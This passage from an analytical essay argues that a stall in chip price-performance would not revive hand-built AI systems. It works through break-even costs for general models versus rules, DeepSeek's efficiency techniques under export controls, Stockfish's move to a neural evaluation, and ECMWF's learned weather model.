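| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7 × 10²³ |
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 38 × 10²³ |
| BLOOM 176B | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 4 × 10²³ |

Training Llama 3 8B therefore took about a fifth as much computation as training Falcon, and nearly twice as much as training BLOOM, another large model that small ones now beat. Beating Falcon with so much less computation is still impressive and shows that methods and data improved, but it doesn't show that Meta would have gained little from training a larger model with the same methods. Larger Llama 3.1 models had longer time horizons, although the gains shrank somewhat at the largest sizes.

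Hooker makes a stronger argument when she says that scaling laws predict how well a model predicts text, but not how well it does useful tasks. The Claude Sonnet models that Kaplan compared are a good example.

Other evidence, such as the faster progress Epoch AI measured after April 2024, suggests that returns have not faded overall. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 predicted text much better than its predecessors and scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. This suggests that pretraining still improves models, though the gain may have come from better algorithms. Computation also matters when a model is running. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, compares the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve each of 289 programming and security tasks. Tasks that take people longer generally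 needed more tokens, so an agent with a fixed number of tokens would run out on the longest tasks first.

So a company could accept Hooker's point about the size of training runs and still want more chips, to run more experiments and let its models work for longer.

### Why a stall could still come

The pessimistic forecasts tended to treat as fixed something that engineers were about to improve. Thompson and colleagues extrapolated the trend from existing methods, and Lohn and Musser expected little further gain from lower-precision numbers or parallel training. Epoch's model of a plateau in GPU performance left out matrix units. Forecasters also underestimated spending, as analysts did again in 2026.

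But chips kept getting cheaper throughout, so no real stall tested these forecasts. A stall would also be easy to miss while spending grows quickly. Suppose the most expensive training run costs $500 million and the computation used for such runs keeps growing fivefold a year. The cost would pass $1 trillion in just under six years if price-performance improved 35% a year, and in just under five if it stopped improving. Most of the growth in computation has to come from cheaper chips only when companies can't raise spending any further.

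Some of the ways companies have kept computation growing will also run out. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, have increased their computing power faster than the world's total has grown by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers together probably still use less than half of it, but once they have most of the supply, their computing power can grow only about as fast as chip production does.

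Long trends in computing have stopped before, as the rise in clock speeds did when Dennard scaling broke down.

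## Would scarce computation bring back hand-built systems?

A stall in chip prices would probably not bring hand-built systems back. Developers can spread the cost of training a general model over all the tasks people use it for, while they have to recover the cost of a hand-built system from one task, and a stall raises neither cost. Where computation has been scarce, developers have mostly made learning systems that need less of it. In weather forecasting, the hand-built system needs more computation than the learned one.

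### How many tasks justify a general model

Suppose, for illustration, that training a general model costs $500 million and a rule-based system costs $5 million per task, with $2 million for writing the rules and $600,000 a year for maintaining them over five years. If the two approaches work equally well and cost nothing to run, the general model is cheaper when it handles more than 100 tasks ($500 million ÷ $5 million).

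With running costs included, the formula is

break-even number of tasks = T ÷ (H − r × v)

where T is the cost of training the general model, H is the cost of a hand-built system for one task, r is the extra cost of answering one request with the model, and v is the number of requests per task.

The prices charged by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, give a realistic value for r. *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Doets, 2026) lists the off-peak price of the company's September 2026 model as $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. Peak prices are twice as high (DeepSeek, 2026), so a peak-time request with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs $0.0012. Simple rules cost almost nothing to run, so r is also about $0.0012.

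| Requests per task over five years | Break-even with V4.1-Flash's running costs | Break-even with a model ten times as expensive to run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 tasks | 100 tasks |
| 100 million | 102 tasks | 132 tasks |
| 1 billion | 132 tasks | never |
| 4 billion | 2,500 tasks | never |
| 5 billion | never | never |

"Never" means that running the model on one task costs more than the whole hand-built system.

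A business with one task to automate can rent a model that someone else has trained, so it doesn't have to find 99 other tasks. It only has to compare the $5 million cost of rules with its bill for tokens. At V4.1-Flash's peak prices, rules become cheaper above 4.2 billion requests in five years, or about 2.3 million a day.

The figure of 100 tasks is probably too low for a leading laboratory, because final training runs used only an estimated tenth of OpenAI's research computation in 2024. If a laboratory had to recover ten times the cost of its final run, it would need 1,000 tasks. That is still few for a model that people use for translation, programming, homework and many other things. For many of these tasks, nobody knows how to write adequate rules.

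### What a stall would change

If computation per dollar kept doubling every two and a half years, the same training run would cost $125 million after five years and the break-even point would fall to 25 tasks. If computation per dollar stopped rising, the break-even point would stay at 100 tasks, and hand-built systems would become neither more nor less competitive.

Better algorithms would probably keep lowering the break-even point anyway. If they improved only 1.5-fold a year, which is the low estimate for pretraining at small scale, the $500 million run would cost $66 million after five years, and the general model would break even at 13 tasks.

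Slower progress could also let laboratories keep each model for longer. A laboratory that trains a new $500 million model every year spends $2.5 billion over five years, so it needs to use the models for 500 tasks to match the cost of hand-built rules that last five years. If progress were slow enough that it needed only two models in that time, 200 tasks would be enough. Existing models would also keep working throughout the stall, and nobody would have to pay to train them again.

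### What would favour rules

More expensive computation would raise the break-even point. The price of renting an H100 rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026. If training costs rose by the same percentage, the break-even point would rise from 100 tasks to 138. If computation became three times as expensive, the break-even point would rise to 300 tasks, and a business with one task would prefer rules once it had more than 1.4 billion requests, down from 4.2 billion.

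Very high volume on a narrow task also favours rules over a large general model. But a company with billions of similar requests could instead train a small network for that task. If the small network needed a hundredth of V4.1-Flash's computation, a billion requests would cost about $12,000 instead of $1.2 million. Rules would then have to be better than the small network or cheaper to build, which is much harder than beating the large model on cost.

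Rule-based systems seem most likely to return if building them by hand becomes cheaper. If coding agents cut the cost of such a system from $5 million to $500,000, the break-even point would rise to 1,000 tasks. A business with one task would prefer rules if it handled more than 417 million requests, or about 230,000 a day. But a coding agent is a general model, so someone would still have to pay to train it. The finished program might look like a 1980s expert system, but a learned model would have supplied much of its knowledge.

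### Chinese laboratories under export controls

Chinese AI companies have been short of advanced chips for four years. The United States restricted exports of these chips to China in October 2022, tightened the rules in 2023 and extended them in April 2025 to the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. It partly loosened the rules later that year. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing capacity. Huawei, the main domestic alternative, accounted for only about 6% of AI chips worldwide in 2025.

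Export controls are a harsher test than a stall in chip prices, because they made good chips harder to get than before. DeepSeek responded by making general models that need less computation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, a language model with 1.6 trillion parameters that uses only 49 billion of them for each token. By DeepSeek's own estimate, V4-Pro was about three to six months behind the best American models on reasoning tests.

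V4.1-Flash followed in September. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), its base model matches V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding with a third as many parameters in total and a quarter as many used for each token. DeepSeek admits that the finished model still trails the largest models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge.

Training these models took little computation by the standards of the leading American companies. V4-Pro's pretraining took about 10²⁵ FLOP, counting six operations per active parameter for each of its 33 trillion training tokens. That is roughly a fiftieth of Grok 4's total, although that total includes reinforcement learning. Renting H100s for V4-Pro's pretraining at March 2026 prices would have cost about $16 million if the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed. In the break-even model, a run that cheap would need only four tasks to break even,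 instead of 100. The true cost is higher because the $16 million leaves out experiments, reinforcement learning and salaries, but DeepSeek clearly made the general approach cheaper.

It also charged half price at off-peak times to encourage customers to use chips that would otherwise be idle. But not all of its efficiency gains led to lower prices. *AgBench* (2026) lists the older V4-Flash at $0.14 per million tokens read and $0.28 per million written, so writing with V4.1-Flash costs at least twice as much. V4.1-Flash is larger and better, but customers who were happy with V4-Flash gained little.

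DeepSeek has also been moving to domestic chips. Feng reported in June that Chinese chips were good at running models but struggled with training them (2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*). DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on domestic chips was a major priority, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. The company reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*).

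In December, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run V4.1-Flash on Huawei's chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Chu reports that DeepSeek wants to help other teams do the same (*Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, 2026). Most such software was written for Nvidia's chips, so each company that switched had to adapt it from scratch.

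DeepSeek did not replace its learned models with hand-written rules, and neither did the Chinese laboratories behind Kimi and GLM, the open models that DeepSeek compares with its own. This is better evidence than the 2026 rise in rents, because the shortage lasted long enough to build an expert system. But companies founded to build general models were unlikely to switch to rules, and they could also get some foreign chips and learn from foreign research. American laboratories with far more chips use many of the same techniques, so the controls don't fully explain DeepSeek's efficiency.

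### Mixture of experts

Most of a language model's parameters are in blocks that process each token separately. In an ordinary (dense) model, every token goes through the whole block. A mixture-of-experts model divides the block into many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

Suppose a router gives four experts scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and keeps the best two. It rescales their scores to add up to 1, giving 0.625 and 0.375. The block's output is then 0.625 times the first expert's output plus 0.375 times the second's, and the other two experts are not run. The router and the experts learn together during training which expert should handle what, without anyone assigning subjects such as chemistry or French in advance.

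vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model, explains that each token goes to 6 of 384 experts plus one that processes every token. The model has 552 billion parameters in its main network but uses only 16 billion to write a token. At two operations per parameter, that takes 32 billion operations instead of 1.1 trillion, a 35-fold saving. The comparison is generous, because a dense model with 552 billion parameters would probably be better, and a much smaller one might match V4.1-Flash.

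The saving applies only to arithmetic, so the chips still need enough memory for all the experts. They also have to exchange data whenever a token's experts are on different chips. DeepSeek reduced the resulting delays by sending data to one group of experts while another group was calculating. In ordinary use, this made V4 run 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast.

V4.1-Flash needs only 8 billion parameters to read a token because most of the input skips the upper half of its 40 layers. The upper layers instead get information about earlier text from the output of layer 20. This nearly halves the computation for reading, which is especially useful for agents because they read far more than they write.

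### Sparse attention

Attention is the part of a language model that lets it use earlier text. In standard attention, the model compares each token with every token before it. A text of a million tokens requires about 500 billion comparisons each time attention runs, and doubling the text's length quadruples that number.

DeepSeek-V4 avoids most of these comparisons. Some of its layers merge each small group of neighbouring tokens into one entry, quickly score each entry for relevance, and apply full attention only to the highest-scoring ones. The model also keeps the most recent tokens uncompressed, because they tend to matter most. Other layers merge much larger groups and then apply full attention to every entry.

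For example, if the model merges a million tokens in groups of four, it gets 250,000 entries. If it keeps the best 1,000, full attention covers 0.4% of the entries. The model still has to score all 250,000, but it can do this in 4-bit arithmetic.

On a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and a tenth as much memory for the conversation. The saving over standard attention is larger, because V3.2 already used a form of sparse attention. The saving is small on short texts, where attention is a small part of the work.

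V4.1-Flash goes further by sharing entries between layers and storing them as 4-bit numbers. When the text grows from 4,000 tokens to a million, the computation per token rises by only a quarter. Each token takes up 890 bytes of the model's long-range memory, 1/437 as much as in DeepSeek's first model. A million tokens therefore take up 0.9 gigabytes, whereas the first model would have needed 389, more than Nvidia's B300 can hold.

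### Distillation

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns from the output of a larger one (the teacher). Suppose a training text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra." In ordinary training, the student learns only that "Canberra" was the right word. A teacher might give "Canberra" a probability of 90%, "Sydney" 8% and "Melbourne" 2%, which also shows that the other two are plausible mistakes. The student therefore learns more from each example.

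In 2025, DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into one with 14 billion parameters by training the smaller model on R1's answers. The smaller model solved 69.7% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. R1 used 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so the smaller model needed about 2.6 times less arithmetic per token and 48 times less storage. Whether that saving is worth a loss of ten percentage points depends on the task. Distillation also doesn't save the computation needed to train the larger model.

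For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding, agent work and following instructions, then combined them through distillation. A single student model generated its own answers and learned to match the probabilities that the specialists gave to each word. The specialists were still learned models, and DeepSeek used them to build a better general one.

### Whose victory would this be?

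Brooks could reasonably count all this as a win for human knowledge. People designed the experts, the compression and the training recipe, and the decision to keep recent tokens uncompressed reflects a fact about language. DeepSeek's account of V4.1-Flash also supports him. It reports no new algorithms for training after pretraining and says that all the important changes were in the data, including large numbers of practice tasks. People designed the pipelines that produce those tasks, although the pipelines now run automatically.

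But DeepSeek's router learns which experts to use, and the model learns which passages are relevant. The engineers did not write rules for chemistry, law or programming, and the same design works for all three. Digital's R1, by contrast, needed new rules whenever the company changed its computers. In the break-even model, efficiency engineering lowers T and r for every task at once, while knowledge engineering helps with only one task at a time.

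Suppose a team of engineers costs $50 million and halves the cost of a $500 million training run. If we count their pay, as Brooks would want, the total falls to $300 million, and the number of tasks needed to break even falls from 100 to 60. In a stall, most human ingenuity would probably go into savings like this one, which would make hand-built systems less competitive.

A reader of Brooks's post suggested building in knowledge that rules out wrong answers without ruling out right ones. This is a useful middle position, but it is hard to know which knowledge does that.

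### Stockfish

Chess programs allow a fairer comparison of rules and learning, because both can run on the same computer. The program Stockfish searches many moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches. Until 2020 it scored them with a formula that experts had written from chess concepts and tuned in thousands of test games. Scoring positions is a narrow task that Stockfish may repeat hundreds of millions of times per second, so simple rules ought to do well at it.

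Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* describes the small neural network that replaced the formula. The network runs on ordinary processors and needs little computation because a move changes only a small part of the board. In a simplified version, its first layer stores a list of numbers for each piece on each square and adds the lists for the pieces present. If there are 30 pieces and one moves to an empty square, the program can subtract one list and add another instead of adding all 30 again.

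The developers tested the two versions against each other with equal thinking time. In 60,000 games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, for a score of 63%. That is a lead of about 93 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings.

By August 2023 the formula was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, according to *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow*, a forum copy of Stockfish's own documentation. With that gap, the formula would be expected to score about 19% against the network. The developers deleted it, explaining that it made up about a quarter of the code but no longer mattered for playing strength, according to Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*. It was last used to score nearly decided positions quickly. Stockfish 16.1 used a second, smaller network for these positions, and version 19 dropped that network too.

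Stockfish still uses human chess knowledge. Stockfish 18 gave the network new inputs showing which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. The two versions gained up to 46 and 44 Elo points, although other changes contributed. Brooks could fairly claim these inputs as human knowledge, but the network now learns how much a threat matters, which people decided themselves in the old formula.

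Stockfish also benefits from distillation. Its developers trained version 18's network on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela, a chess program with a much larger network. The training took a lot of computation, but the program plays better than any human even on an old computer. If chips stopped improving, nobody would have a reason to go back to the formula.

### Weather forecasting

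The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a hand-built system and a learned one side by side. The hand-built one, IFS, divides the atmosphere into cells about 9 km across and uses the laws of physics to calculate how wind, temperature and moisture change in each cell over a short time. It then repeats the calculation until it reaches the end of the forecast.

The learned system, AIFS, is a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours ago. It then uses its own prediction as input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. ECMWF first trained it on single steps and then on chains of up to 72 hours, which teaches it to handle its own errors.

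*AIFS* (2024) reports that learned forecasts take minutes on a single GPU, while physics-based ones need about 1,000 ordinary processors. ECMWF (2025) reports that AIFS uses about 1,000 times less energy per forecast than physics-based models and is up to 20% more accurate on many measures, including the paths of tropical cyclones. In 2026 ECMWF compared the gain in accuracy to that from ten years of research on physics-based models.

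Part of the energy saving comes from a coarser grid. ECMWF's learned ensemble, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts, has a grid spacing of 31 km (ECMWF, 2025). A physics model at that spacing would need about 12 times fewer cells and could take time steps about 3.4 times as long, so it would need roughly 40 times less computation. If energy use fell in proportion, learning would still account for a large saving, a factor of about 25. The learned forecasts are also more accurate on many measures, despite the coarser grid.

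In weather forecasting, a stall would favour the learned system. Halving the grid spacing of ECMWF's physics model would make it more detailed but take about eight times as much computation, because the model would have four times as many cells and twice as many time steps. If computation per dollar doubled every two and a half years, ECMWF could afford this on the same budget after seven and a half years. In a stall, it would have to spend about eight times as much on computation.

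ECMWF seems to agree. In slides for its users, it lists protection against changes in the supercomputer market as one reason to develop forecasting systems that are learned from start to finish (ECMWF, 2026). The next major scientific update of its physics model also has to wait for its next supercomputer.

### Where hand-designed methods still win

The strongest counterexample, also at ECMWF, is the step that estimates the current state of the whole atmosphere before either system can make a forecast. ECMWF combines a recent short forecast with about 60 million observations from satellites, planes, buoys and other instruments. Its method, 4D-Var, adjusts the estimated starting point until a physics model run from it agrees with the observations over a period of time. AIFS depends on these estimates for training and for each new forecast. ECMWF considers fully learned alternatives unproven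 for daily use.

This dependence can cause trouble when the estimates change. While preparing a more accurate version of 4D-Var for its May 2026 upgrade, ECMWF found that the new estimates made AIFS forecasts significantly worse. It had to retrain AIFS on them before the upgrade went live, while the physics model needed no retraining.

Physics also does better where small features of the landscape matter. Gascón (2026), in *Comparing AIFS and high-resolution IFS (4.4km) simulations for 2-m temperature extremes*, compared forecasts of very cold winter weather with measurements. The table gives average errors at individual stations for forecasts three days ahead:

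| Station | Physics model (IFS) | Learned model (AIFS) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat land | 0.6 °C too cold | 1.3 °C too warm |
| Valley, daily average | 1.9 °C too warm | 5.0 °C too warm |
| Valley, midnight | 0.6 °C too warm | 5.3 °C too warm |
| Mountain top | 4.6 °C too cold | 1.4 °C too cold |

AIFS completely missed the cold air that collects in valleys on clear, still nights. It did better on mountain tops and, over many stations, on flat land, where it gave fewer false alarms of extreme cold. In summer it gave many more false alarms of extreme heat. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* also reports that the learned ensemble does worse high in the atmosphere.

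These are real advantages for physics, but the physics model uses far more computation to achieve them, so scarce computation is unlikely to make them spread. ECMWF (2026) reports that the latest AIFS already beats the physics model on waves and snow cover, so the advantages may even shrink. The dependence on 4D-Var could last longer in a stall if a learned replacement needs much more computation to train. But 4D-Var already needs so much computation that ECMWF struggles to finish a more detailed version in time for each forecast.

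Hand-designed knowledge can also help inside a learned system. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports much better rain forecasts after ECMWF added physical constraints to the network. Such constraints, like the rule that rainfall can't be negative, take almost no computation and exclude only wrong answers. If chips stopped getting cheaper for the work they do, developers would have more reason to look for constraints to add to learned models, as DeepMind did when it built geometry into AlphaFold 2.

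When people know an exact procedure for a task, hand-designed methods easily beat learned ones at equal computation. A processor can add two whole numbers with one instruction, while the language model V4.1-Flash needs about 32 billion operations to write each token of the answer and may still get it wrong. Hand-written programs are also better for sorting a list or applying a tax formula. People already use them for these tasks, and they would not gain exact procedures for other tasks if chips stopped getting cheaper. A payroll department would keep its tax formulas either way, and a language model that has to work out someone's tax can run the same program.
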